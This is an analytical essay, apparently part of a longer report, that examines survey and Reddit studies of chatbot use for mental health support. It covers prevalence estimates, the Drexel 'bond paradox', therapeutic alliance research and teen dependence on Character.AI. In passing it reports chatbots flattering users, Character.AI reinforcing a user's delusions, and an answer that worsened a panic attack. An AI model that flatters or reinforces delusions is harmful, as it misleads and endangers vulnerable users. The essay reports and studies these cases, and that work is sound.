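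A US survey asked about doctors specifically. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative panel in November 2025, and 1,009 responded. After weighting, 19.2% had at some time asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The share was 27.7% among those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months. For 1,000 young people, the published percentages work out as follows:

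| | Had used AI for advice | Had not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke to a physician | 58 | 153 | 211 |
| Did not | 134 | 655 | 789 |
| Total | 192 | 808 | 1,000 |

Young people who had recently spoken to a physician were more likely to use AI than those who hadn't (28% versus 17%). But about 70% of the AI users hadn't recently spoken to a physician. A headline could accurately describe AI as something patients use alongside care or as something people mostly use without it, depending on which figure it used.

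The link with seeing a physician seems to conflict with the survey of 18- to 24-year-olds, in which recent AI users weren't more likely to seek professional help. The two studies may have measured different things, because a doctor can bring up mood at a routine check-up, so a 14-year-old may have "spoken to a physician" without seeking help. McBain and colleagues also didn't ask about diagnoses, so the people who had seen a doctor may have been more distressed.

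Most of the AI users in their survey (63%) had told nobody about using AI. Only 16% had told a trusted adult, a group that includes parents, teachers and physicians. About 30% had recently discussed their mental health with a physician, so at least four in ten of those patients hadn't told that physician about the chatbot.

### Why estimates range from 3% to 54%

Other surveys give far higher figures than 2.7%. Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* covers teenagers in England and Wales, and the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) covers the university's own students. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* gives figures for adults. So do Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, on a poll for the charity Mental Health UK, and Open Minds' *More Than Half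 Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, on a survey for George Mason University. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports on a study in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* of adults who already used generative AI.

| Source | People asked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students in England, mostly 11–18 | Choosing AI from a list of sources of support, past year | 2.7% |
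| Pew Research Center | US adults | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 US residents aged 12–21 | Ever asking for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 people aged 13–17 in England and Wales | Mental health support, past year | 25% |
| University of Bath | 2,020 students at one university | Mental health support, past six months | 25% |
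| Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other help | Nearly a third |
| Healthcare Management | UK adults | Supporting mental health or wellbeing | 37% |
| Open Minds | 507 US adults | Managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |

The most puzzling difference is between the two surveys of teenagers in England, one of which found nine times as much use as the other. Okechukwu and colleagues attribute some of the gap to how the questions were framed. Many surveys ask what people use AI for and list mental health as one of the uses, whereas theirs asked where students had got mental health support and listed AI as one of the sources. A boy who complained to ChatGPT about his parents might tick "mental health" in the first kind of survey, but he might not think of himself as having "accessed support".

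Age also contributes to the gap but can't explain most of it. More than half of the students in the 2.7% survey were in the youngest group, aged about 11 to 14, and McBain and colleagues found less use at those ages. But even if all 662 users had been in the older year groups, the rate in those groups would have been about 6%, a quarter of the Youth Endowment Fund's figure.

Among adults, the rate of using AI for emotional support differs greatly depending on whether it is a share of all adults or only of chatbot users. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 49% of the 5,119 US adults in a 2026 Pew survey used chatbots. If 10% of adults use them for emotional support, that is about 20% of chatbot users. Gawel's "nearly a third" is a share of AI users, so it should be compared with the 20%, not the 10%. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, apparently the preprint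 of the study he reports on, puts the exact figure at 29.3% of 584 users. The study covers a broader set of uses than Pew's question, which could explain much of the remaining difference.

The same study found that almost half of AI users with severe psychological distress turned to the technology for help. In the Bath survey, the share was a quarter among all respondents and more than a third among those with very low wellbeing. A sample with many distressed people will therefore produce a high figure whatever the question.

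The 53.6% in the George Mason survey is hard to believe as a figure for US adults, because it is higher than the share who used any chatbot in Pew's survey about two months later. "Managing stress" is a broad description that might include asking for a bedtime routine, but that can't fully explain a figure higher than total chatbot use. A random sample of 507 people has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and even at the bottom of that range, practically every chatbot user in the country would have to be using one for mental health. The sample probably contained too many chatbot users.

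People who care about a topic are also more likely to answer a survey about it. *One in four students use AI for mental health support* (Waterman, 2026) reports a response rate of 9.1% at Bath. A quarter of the 2,020 respondents is about 505 students, out of some 22,000 at the university. If no other students there had used AI for mental health support, the true share would be 2.3%. That assumption is far too pessimistic, but it shows how much the one-in-four figure depends on whether respondents resemble the students who didn't answer.

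Published estimates vary even more than the figures in the table. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 40% of a sample of first-year applied psychology students had used chatbots this way, compared with 5% of 428 US students in a survey from early 2024. It also cites a 2026 review by Bodner and colleagues, in which published estimates ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users. The reviewers' own estimate was about 27%.

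Pew's figure of 10% of US adults is the most useful of these for estimating how many people use AI for support, because Pew recruits its panel by random sampling and asks a plain question. The share falls steeply with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives 20% for adults under 30, 13% for those aged 30 to 49, 4% for those aged 50 to 64 and 2% for those 65 and over.

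### The two survey figures in Drexel's announcement

According to Drexel University's announcement, almost half of US adults use AI for mental health, nearly five times Pew's figure. The announcement's figure almost certainly comes from a 2025 survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues at Sentio.

*Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* describes the survey as covering 499 US adults with self-identified mental health conditions, of whom 48.7% used tools like ChatGPT for mental health help. The researchers recruited participants online and did not select them at random from the population. Sentio's own description is narrower and covers only those who use LLMs.

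These descriptions differ on whether everyone in the sample already used LLMs. If they did, the share among all people with mental health conditions would be lower than 48.7%, because some of them never use LLMs. The figure doesn't apply to US adults in general under either description, so the announcement is wrong on this point.

The announcement may also be wrong to attribute the survey to the American Psychological Association. Sentio's team published a later study in *Practice Innovations*, one of the association's journals. If the survey appeared there too, someone may have assumed that the association ran it because its journal published it.

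The announcement's other figure, one in eight, has a much better basis if it refers to young people. McBain, Cantor and their colleagues ran an earlier survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, and 13.1% said they had used generative AI for mental health advice. Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots* puts the nationwide equivalent at about 5.4 million people. But the figure may instead refer to a different group, "all users" in a Surgo Health survey. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) reports that about 12% of them were struggling with their mental health and using AI to cope.

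Five days after Drexel's announcement, McBain and colleagues published the newer figure of 19.2%. They say the figure rose by almost half in a year, and they date the earlier survey to 2024. But the Brown University School of Public Health (2025), where one of the researchers works, says that survey took place in February and March 2025. If Brown is right, the rise took only eight or nine months.

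The growth seems to have come from occasional users. In the earlier survey, 66% of those who used AI for mental health advice did so at least monthly, or 8.6% of all respondents. In the later one, 42.8% of a larger group of users did, or 8.2% of all respondents. The wording of the questions changed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no increase in regular use. Both surveys count anyone who has asked AI for such advice even once as a user, including someone who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam.

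### People in therapy, people who can't get it and people who don't want it

A better test of Drexel's claim would divide AI users by whether they have access to therapy and whether they want it. No survey in the table does this fully, but several do part of it.

*Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* reports a survey of people who had used Ash, an AI wellbeing tool that its maker withdrew from the market. The survey comes closest to asking directly about the role of AI. Among those who now used general-purpose AI instead, it was the main source of support for 31.6%, one of several for 43.4%, and a backup when nothing else was available for 14.5%. Respondents gave access and cost among their reasons.

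The most common answer was that AI was one source among several, which fits the Drexel researchers' view. But nearly a third relied mainly on AI, far more than the roughly 3% of Drexel posts that describe AI as better than therapy. That label records how good people judged AI to be, though, not how much they relied on it. Former Ash users had also already chosen software for this purpose, so they probably rely on AI more than most people do.

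Sentio's later study analysed 243 written accounts by US adults with ongoing mental health conditions who had used LLMs in the past year. Three common uses were unloading feelings, rehearsing difficult conversations and asking whether a reaction was normal, all of which people with a therapist could do between sessions. One participant who was panicking while driving through Chicago pulled into a parking lot, told an LLM about it and practised calming activities for about 20 minutes before driving on. A therapist treating a fear of driving might well be pleased that the patient continued the journey, but might also want to discuss whether they could have done so without the AI.

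Another participant had people to talk to after a death in the family but couldn't reach any of them in the middle of the night, and used AI "until I could talk to somebody".

The figures for people who can't get therapy are rough. In the English school survey, 54% of AI users had used no health or social care services, and 63% had wanted more support. These add up to 117%, so at least 17% of the AI users, and at most 54%, were in both groups. Not all of them wanted therapy, because the question also covered other kinds of support. But even 17% is twice the share of students who had used only AI, the group that Okechukwu and colleagues treat as having substituted AI for other help.

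In the British poll, 41% of chatbot users gave ease of access as a reason, and long waiting times were another. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* concludes that chatbots are filling gaps left by overstretched services. But ease of access is an ambiguous reason, because it appeals both to people with no alternative and to people who have one but don't want to make an appointment.

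US data on health in general show a similar mixture. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for Pew. They found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. This is not a mental health figure, although it happens to match the 34% of 18- to 24-year-olds who had used chatbots for mental health support. Some of the reasons suggest use alongside a doctor, such as understanding lab results. Others could apply to people who have no doctor or are avoiding one:

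| Reason for using chatbots for health | Share of all adults | Approximate share of those who use chatbots for health |
|---|---|---|
| They are free or cheap | 22% | 65% |
| The subject is uncomfortable to talk about | 18% | 53% |
| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% | 44% |

Most people gave several reasons, so the same person may be checking what her doctor told her, saving money and avoiding an embarrassing conversation. The three groups can overlap in the same way for therapy. For example, a man who sees a therapist about his drinking but tells only ChatGPT about his sexual worries belongs both to the group in therapy and to the group that doesn't want it.

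People who don't want therapy are the hardest to count, because few surveys include a question about turning it down. Interviews and posts give some of their reasons. Data & Society found people who distrusted therapy, and the earlier Reddit analysis that Santa Clara University summarizes found people who valued ChatGPT as a place to disclose secrets. Dolan mentions a 2024 study in which 19 people who used generative AI for their mental health described it as an "emotional sanctuary". Some also felt rejected when the chatbot's safety measures were triggered. Someone who uses a chatbot to avoid being judged may feel judged when it suddenly suggests calling a helpline.

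In Mental Health UK's poll, 42% of men had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of women, so the organisation hopes chatbots could reach men, who have traditionally been less likely to seek help. Among the young people McBain and colleagues surveyed, however, the odds of using AI for mental health advice were about twice as high for females as for males.

Many people without a therapist may not need one. According to Waterman, 25% of respondents at Bath had used AI for mental health support, but only 8.6% saw it as a personal therapist or coach. So about two-thirds of the users apparently saw it as something else, such as a source of information or advice. The largest group may therefore be people whose chatbot use neither supplements nor replaces therapy.

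### Whether adding a chatbot to therapy helps

Using a chatbot alongside therapy may not help, and users' ratings are a poor guide to whether it does. In McBain and colleagues' American survey, 92% of users found the advice helpful, compared with 56% in the survey of English students. Much of the gap probably comes from the answer options. The Americans could choose "very", "somewhat" or "not" helpful, and two-thirds chose "somewhat". The English students could choose "neither helpful nor unhelpful", and almost a third did. McBain and colleagues add that a chatbot's tendency to flatter may make its advice seem more helpful than it is.

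Sentio's participants described some ways LLMs can fail. Many complained of generic advice they had heard many times before, such as to eat well and exercise. One asked a detailed question during a panic attack and got an answer that made the symptoms worse. Another felt worse when an LLM promised to be "here for you", because it was not a person and could not be. Generic advice wastes a little time, but an answer that worsens panic could set back someone whose therapist is teaching her to let panic pass without looking for danger.

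The public is more pessimistic than users are. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that 36% of US adults thought chatbots did more to hurt people who used them for depression, 17% thought they did more to help, and 33% weren't sure. For loneliness, the shares were 39%, 19% and 27%. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, yet 49% of them thought chatbots hurt lonely people. These are opinions about other people's use, and respondents may be thinking of news stories about suicides rather than people they know.

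Trials can measure AI's effect on symptoms. PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* describes one that tested AI as a replacement for therapy among 995 university students in Israel, aged 18 to 35, with mild to moderate psychological distress. The researchers wanted to know whether a conversational AI agent could rival group therapy, and whether students would form a bond with it that improved their results. A good result in such a trial would be encouraging for people on a waiting list, but it wouldn't show that adding AI helps people who already have a therapist, because the therapist may already provide whatever made the agent useful.

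Researchers could test the Drexel team's idea of AI as support between sessions by recruiting people already in therapy and giving a randomly chosen half of them a chatbot, while everyone continues therapy. The difference between the groups at the end would be the effect of adding the chatbot. The trial would have to be fairly large, because both groups should improve. With about 64 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate benefit of half a standard deviation. To have the same chance of detecting a small benefit of a fifth of a standard deviation, they would need almost 400 in each.

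Trials would also have to measure the right outcome. For the man who dreads phone calls, that would be how many calls he makes, rather than how much he likes practising them with ChatGPT. For the driver who fears she hit a cyclist, it would be how often she asks anyone or anything about it. If a trial counted only her questions to her husband, she would appear to improve even if she asked him five fewer times a week and ChatGPT twenty more.

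A trial of a chatbot that a therapist supervises could succeed without showing that the secret, unplanned use that is common now does any good. In a trial, the therapist would probably know about the chatbot and might choose the exercises, but most of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey had told nobody that they used AI for advice.

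## What went with good and bad experiences

In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) compared each post's sentiment towards AI with their other labels. Posts tended to be positive when people reported good results, trusted the AI or got help with something specific. Feeling a bond with the AI was much less closely linked to sentiment, which led the researchers to warn about chatbots designed to seem warm. These comparisons show which experiences people tended to describe together, but Reddit posts can't replace a trial.

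### How the researchers measured the associations

They used the chi-squared statistic and Cramér's V, which is calculated from it. Suppose 100 posts report results, half of them good and half bad, and half of the posts are positive about AI. If results and sentiment had nothing to do with each other, about 25 posts would fall into each of the four combinations. Suppose the actual counts are these:

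| | Positive about AI | Negative about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good results | 48 | 2 |
| Bad results | 2 | 48 |

To get chi-squared (χ²), one takes the difference between the actual and expected count in each cell, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the four answers. Here that is 4 × 23²/25, or 84.6. Chi-squared grows with the number of posts, so Cramér's V corrects for that:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

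In this formula, n is the number of posts and k is the number of categories in the label with fewer. Both labels have two, so k − 1 is 1 and V is √(84.6/100), or 0.92. A V of 0 means no association, and a V of 1 means you can work out either label from the other.

For visible results in the Drexel study, chi-squared was 1906.51 and n was 2,120, so V is √(1906.51/2,120), or 0.95. The full set is as follows:

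| Label compared with sentiment | Cramér's V | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Visible results | 0.95 | 2,120 |
| Trust | 0.91 | 764 |
| Output quality | 0.90 | 1,981 |
| Usefulness | 0.76 | 2,612 |
| Perceived risks | 0.43 | 2,902 |
| Ease of use | 0.40 | 538 |
| Social influence | 0.02 | 2,902 |
| Task | 0.93 | 2,414 |
| Goal | 0.79 | 1,954 |
| Bond | 0.12 | 855 |

In the 100-post example, a V of 0.12 would mean counts of 28, 22, 22 and 28. Someone who knew only whether the bond was strong or weak could guess the sentiment correctly 56 times out of 100, compared with 50 by tossing a coin. The association is statistically significant, but with 855 posts that only means it is unlikely to be zero.

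The lower values aren't all comparable with the higher ones, because V can't always reach 1. Only about a tenth of the 538 posts that mention ease of use call AI difficult. If 39% of the 538 are negative, the same share as in the whole sample without neutral posts, then most of the negative ones must call AI easy, and V can't exceed about 0.43. The 0.40 for ease of use could therefore be close to its maximum.

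### Why the highest values say little about causes

An association of 0.95 is so strong that the two labels probably measure much the same thing. Someone who writes that ChatGPT cured his insomnia has reported a good result, and he is unlikely to be negative about ChatGPT in the same post. The association shows that people like a chatbot when they think it has helped them, but it doesn't show that the chatbot actually helped.

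The definitions make some of this overlap unavoidable. For the task label, the prompt's question was "Is the AI helping through meaningful therapeutic actions", so a post about a breathing exercise that did nothing is likely to be labeled "misaligned" as well as "negative". The prompt defined bond as "Emotional connection or trust the user feels toward the AI", which doesn't mention being helped. This wording may explain some of the gap in V between task (0.93) and bond (0.12). The paper's table of definitions describes a bond as feeling supported, understood or safe, which is closer to praise, and a prompt with those words might have produced a higher V for bond.

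Shared labelling mistakes can also raise V. Suppose two labels would always match if the model made no mistakes, but it gets each one wrong in 10% of posts. If the mistakes are independent, the labels will match in only 82% of posts, and V will fall to 0.64. A V above 0.9 means either that the model rarely confuses good with bad or that its mistakes often coincide. GPT-5.2 produced the labels for results, trust, quality and usefulness in a single pass over each post, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The task label came from Gemini 3 Pro and the sentiment label probably from GPT-5.2, which scored higher on sentiment. Their V was still 0.93, so using one model can't be the whole explanation, though both models labelled the same text and could have made some of the same mistakes.

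The researchers also dropped the 2,198 neutral posts, which probably include many with mixed feelings, the kind in which results and sentiment don't match. Leaving them out probably had a moderate effect on the figures. If the neutral posts divide between good and bad results in the same proportions as the others, including them would lower V from 0.95 to 0.86 for results and from 0.93 to 0.81 for task.

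Aghakhani and Rezapour write in their conclusion that engagement was "driven primarily by perceived outcomes", trust and response quality. "Driven" implies causation, which these figures don't establish. They are more accurate in their limitations section, where they write that posts can't directly reveal the causal effects of using AI over time.

### Sentiment in place of continued use

"Engagement" is also a problem, because the researchers had little information about who kept using AI. Only 700 posts express an intention to continue and 186 an intention to stop, so the researchers treated positive sentiment as a sign of continued use and negative sentiment as a sign of stopping.

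This is a fair assumption for most software, because people usually give up programs they dislike. But a person who depends on a chatbot may dislike it and keep using it, like the writer whose delusions Character.AI reinforced. Under the researchers' rule, that person's negative post counts as a sign of stopping. The rule can also fail in the other direction, as when a man grateful to ChatGPT for getting him through a divorce no longer needs it.

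This weakens one of the paper's main claims, that results and trust shape engagement more than an emotional bond alone does. If a bond keeps some people using a chatbot that makes them unhappy, the researchers count those people as leaving. They could partly check for this by using the 886 posts with a stated intention to see how often sentiment and intention differ, particularly in posts about companionship. That check would still miss people who intend to stop but don't.

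### The "bond paradox"

Drexel University says the researchers found a "bond paradox". People had better experiences when AI helped with specific tasks and goals, but a strong emotional bond without clear goals or useful tasks "was more often linked to risks". Drexel gives companionship and repeated reassurance seeking as the main examples, and says these users more often described dependence, worsening symptoms, shame and guilt. Aghakhani concludes that AI tools "should not just be designed to feel warm or human-like" and need clear boundaries and safeguards.

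The idea is plausible and less paradoxical than its name suggests, since Bordin also thought that a bond works together with tasks and goals. But the paper offers little direct evidence that such bonds are linked to harm.

The V of 0.12 shows a weak association between bond strength and sentiment, which is not evidence of harm. V has no plus or minus sign, so it doesn't show whether posts with strong bonds were more positive or more negative. The association could be weak because some people with strong bonds are unhappy, which is the paradox, or because some people with weak bonds are content, like a woman who says ChatGPT is just a tool and that it got her kitchen clean. The second group would lower V even if nobody had become too attached.

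Few posts bear on the question. About 21% have a bond label, and most of those bonds are weak. Only 7.9% of posts, or about 405, describe a strong one. In 179 of these, the task and goal were aligned too. The other 226 or so, 4.4% of the sample, lack a useful task, a shared goal, or both, though some may just not mention them. The researchers don't report how many of the 226 describe dependence.

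The researchers say that posts combining a strong bond with negative sentiment often reported addiction and emotional dependence. But the people who wrote those posts were both attached to a chatbot and unhappy about AI, so it is not surprising that many of them named the attachment as the problem. To know whether strong bonds are risky, we would need to know how many of the people with strong bonds were unhappy.

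The researchers also report that "misaligned" alliances were more frequent when people used AI for companionship, but this doesn't support the paradox. They counted an alliance as misaligned only if the task and goal were misaligned and the bond was weak, which was true of 83 posts. These people wanted company and didn't get much, like the writer who was hurt when a Bing AI said it didn't want to be friends. The paradox describes a strong bond without a useful task. Posts with that combination fit neither this category nor the strongly aligned one, so the V of 0.95 that the researchers report for the overall alliance leaves them out.

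### Other reasons bonds and risks might go together

Even if a full count showed more dependence among people with strong bonds, the bonds might not be the cause, because distress may come first. In *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025) studied people who signed up for Clare, a voice chatbot for mental health support. The authors' affiliations include Clare's maker. They measured loneliness at the start, and three to five days later 348 people rated their alliance with Clare. Lonelier people reported stronger bonds (a correlation of 0.21), and people with more anxiety and depression reported stronger alliances overall (0.37). Hardly any of those who signed up had used Clare before, so it can't have caused the loneliness.

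These correlations are modest, and loneliness was as closely related to the task and goal scores as to the bond score. Loneliness could help explain why attached people report more trouble, but not why the bond and task scores would show different patterns.

The purpose of the conversations could also produce the link. People who want company are more likely to become fond of a chatbot and also more likely to have trouble giving it up. In this invented example, the bond makes no difference to whether people report dependence:

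| Purpose | Strong bond: posts reporting dependence | Weak bond: posts reporting dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Planning | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Total | 31 of 70 (44%) | 29 of 130 (22%) |

In the total, dependence looks twice as common among people with strong bonds, only because most of them were using AI for companionship.

How often people use a chatbot may have a similar effect. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people who reported a stronger alliance used chatbots more often, but not for longer at a time. Someone who opens ChatGPT thirty times a day has more chances both to grow attached to it and to notice that she can't stop using it.

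The results may also reflect what people choose to post about. Someone who is fond of a chatbot and has no trouble with it may never mention the fondness, while someone frightened by their attachment is likely to write about it. Strong bonds would then look riskier than they are, because harmless ones would be missing from the posts.

### How to test the paradox

A first test of the paradox would take little work, because the dataset that Aghakhani and Rezapour released has labels for bond, task, goal, risks, purpose and sentiment. Anyone can use it to count how often posts with strong bonds mention dependence, with and without an aligned task. If the paradox is right, strong bonds should go with more dependence mainly where the task or goal is missing. If they go with more dependence equally in both cases, bonds may be risky in general. If they don't go with more dependence in either case,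 the paradox is wrong.

Researchers should then repeat the comparison within a single purpose, such as companionship, to remove the problem in the invented table. They should include neutral posts and leave out those by people who were only considering AI. The samples would be small. With about 80 posts in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 40% reporting dependence. For the same chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30%, they would need about 290 posts in each group, which is more than the total number of strong-bond posts without full alignment.

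Better counts still couldn't show whether dependence or misaligned tasks came first, because each post describes one moment. All the labels also come from the same text. If a post says someone can't stop talking to a chatbot, the model may label the AI as unhelpful for that reason, and the labeling itself would then create the link between dependence and misaligned tasks.

Researchers would need to follow people over time, measuring their loneliness and distress before they start using a chatbot, then their use, dependence and bond with it every few weeks. They could compare people who were equally dependent in week 2 and see whether those with stronger bonds had become more dependent by week 6. They could also test whether dependence in week 2 predicts a stronger bond later. Records of actual use would help, and companies have plenty. *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental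 Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026) groups users of Ash by eight features of their behaviour. Even with these data, something the researchers hadn't measured might explain both the bond and the dependence, so experiments that vary a chatbot's warmth are more convincing.

### High bond scores for many kinds of chatbot

Outside Reddit, researchers usually measure alliance with a chatbot by replacing "therapist" with the chatbot's name in a psychotherapy questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. Early studies by chatbot companies mainly measured how high people scored. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021), Woebot's maker compared its users' bond scores with published scores from human therapy. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik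 and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression within five days of their installing Wysa, another mental health app.

Later studies have covered a range of products. Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, studied Lumy, a scripted chatbot that coaches people with cancer in relaxation. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, studied Ash, which runs on an LLM. The average bond scores are remarkably alike:

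| Chatbot | When people answered | Average bond score |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot | – | 3.8 |
| Wysa | Within 5 days | 3.98 |
| Clare | After 3–5 days | 3.82 |
| Lumy | Week 4 | 4.04 |
| Ash | Week 6 | 4.09 |

A scripted relaxation coach got about as high a bond score as a far more flexible LLM. People evidently give such products high bond scores readily, some within days. High scores alone don't show that the bond helps users. The review *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* found 12 studies that assessed a bond between person and machine, and notes that some users felt connected while others struggled because the conversation went badly.

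### Whether alliance predicts improvement

In human therapy, stronger alliances tend to go with improvement. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* describes the link as unclear for apps that people use without a therapist's guidance, perhaps because researchers haven't agreed on what an alliance with an app is or measured it well.

The study of Lumy comes closest to testing the Drexel pattern. Schläpfer and colleagues had 117 adults with cancer rate their alliance in week 4 and then measured their distress in week 10, allowing for distress at the start, age, sex and how much they had expected the app to help. These are the correlations, in which a negative number means that a stronger alliance went with less distress:

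| Part of the alliance | Correlation with later distress | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Goal | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Bond | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 |

The order is the same as in the Drexel study, with the bond last, and the paper cites earlier research on internet programs that also found tasks more predictive than bonds. But all three correlations are small (0.20 corresponds to 4% of the variation in distress), and the intervals overlap so much that the bond could matter as much as the other two. At least a quarter of the participants gave the bond the highest possible score, which left little variation to correlate with distress. A strong bond did not go with more distress, as it might have if bonds were harmful.

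The authors also suggest that a bond may result from feeling better early on. A woman who sleeps well after her first relaxation exercises may grow fond of Lumy for that reason. The authors measured alliance only once and didn't measure distress just beforehand, so they couldn't rule this out.

The same problem affects the study of Ash, in which Hull and colleagues followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Alliance in week 2 accounted for 9% of the variation in how much depression improved by week 6, and 11% for anxiety. That is a stronger link than for Lumy, but some people may already have been improving in week 2. The study had no control group, some of its authors work for Ash's maker, and it doesn't report separately how well the bond predicted improvement.

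A larger study of Ash doesn't settle the matter either. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) measured alliance with a single question about shared goals and didn't test whether it predicted improvement. Among 1,284 users, those who sent more messages over four weeks reported a slightly stronger alliance at the end, but not significantly better sleep, relationships or satisfaction with life. The number of days on which people used Ash weakly predicted all four. Using Ash on more days may do more good than sending more messages, even if both make people feel that they and Ash are working together.

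The best evidence against the paradox comes from the randomized trial among 995 Israeli students. Shoshani (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, reports that students who perceived a stronger alliance with the chatbot used it more (a coefficient of 0.31) and improved more. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), the alliance questions covered warmth, empathy and professionalism, which are closer to a bond than to agreement on tasks or goals. Greater use went with fewer symptoms afterwards (−0.58), so the indirect link between alliance and symptoms, the product of the two coefficients, was −0.18.

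In this trial, students who found the chatbot warm tended to do better, apparently because they used it more. But the trial randomized only who got the chatbot, not who found it warm or kept using it. Students who were already feeling better may have done both.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports on 977 students whose groups and results are so similar that they are probably mostly the same people. The lonelier students used the chatbot, Kai, about twice as much as the less lonely ones and improved more. So did students with insecure attachment, who tend to fear rejection or keep others at a distance. One might have expected these students to be most at risk of harm.

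That result may not carry over to companion chatbots or ChatGPT, because Kai combines open conversation with structured exercises, and clinicians review signs of acute distress. The trial also compared anxiety, depression, trauma symptoms, well-being and life satisfaction, but not dependence, so a student who felt calmer but had become dependent on Kai might have counted as a success.

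## Whether chatbot design and heavy use cause dependence

Other researchers have looked for dependence directly, in posts and in experiments. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), a different Drexel team from the one that studied the 5,126 posts, focused on teenagers who use Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, celebrities or bots of their own design. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, they analysed 318 posts from r/CharacterAI by people who identified themselves as 13 to 17 years old.

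### Signs of addiction in 318 posts

The researchers sorted what the teenagers wrote using a common model of behavioural addiction, which has six components. These are the signs of each that they found most often:

| Component | Meaning | Most frequent sign | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Use clashes with other wishes or duties | Frustration at being unable to cut down | 60 (19%) |
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts and routines | Attachment to the bots | 43 (14%) |
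| Withdrawal | Stopping causes distress | Being upset by changes to the site | 22 (7%) |
| Relapse | The person quits and returns | Quitting and returning | 15 (5%) |
| Tolerance | The person needs more for the same effect | Use that began casually and grew | 13 (4%) |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to feel better | Relief from stress or sadness | 13 (4%) |

About a quarter of the posts gave emotional or psychological support as a reason for using Character.AI, while 6% gave creativity or entertainment. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, another skipped classes to use the site, and a third stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to it. In 18 posts, teenagers wrote that they used Character.AI less once they had made friends, started a relationship or become busy with other things. They may have turned to the chatbot for something they later found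 elsewhere.

The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess", "unhealthy" and "quit". This is a good way to find teenagers who worry about their use, but it can't show how many do. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes teens as worried that these attachments are becoming unhealthy. That is true of the teenagers who wrote the posts, but may not be true of teenagers in general.

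The evidence is also weakest for the signs most specific to addiction. Most of the posts under "withdrawal" complain about updates or deleted characters, much as fans complain when a television series is cancelled. Only five posts describe still thinking about the bots after quitting, and only five describe needing more time on the site. The researchers acknowledge that fitting the posts to an addiction model may have oversimplified them. A single coder applied the final labels, and GPT-4o mini, which picked out the posts by teenagers, could infer a writer's age from clues.

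A larger follow-up has some of the same problems. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts in 260 Reddit communities. A model had classified the posts as relevant to teenagers. The teenagers described comfort, a chance to explore who they were, and practice for real relationships, as well as dependence and trouble at school. But the researchers had told the model that extracted the quotations to prioritise dependence, distress and difficulty stopping, so the quotations can't show how common these problems are compared with the benefits. The more useful finding is that users felt guilt, obligation and grief towards characters they knew to be artificial.

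### Heavy use, attachment and addiction

Chatbot addiction is not an official psychiatric diagnosis. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) lists the behavioural addictions in the two main diagnostic manuals. DSM-5-TR includes gambling disorder and classes internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, includes gambling and gaming disorders.

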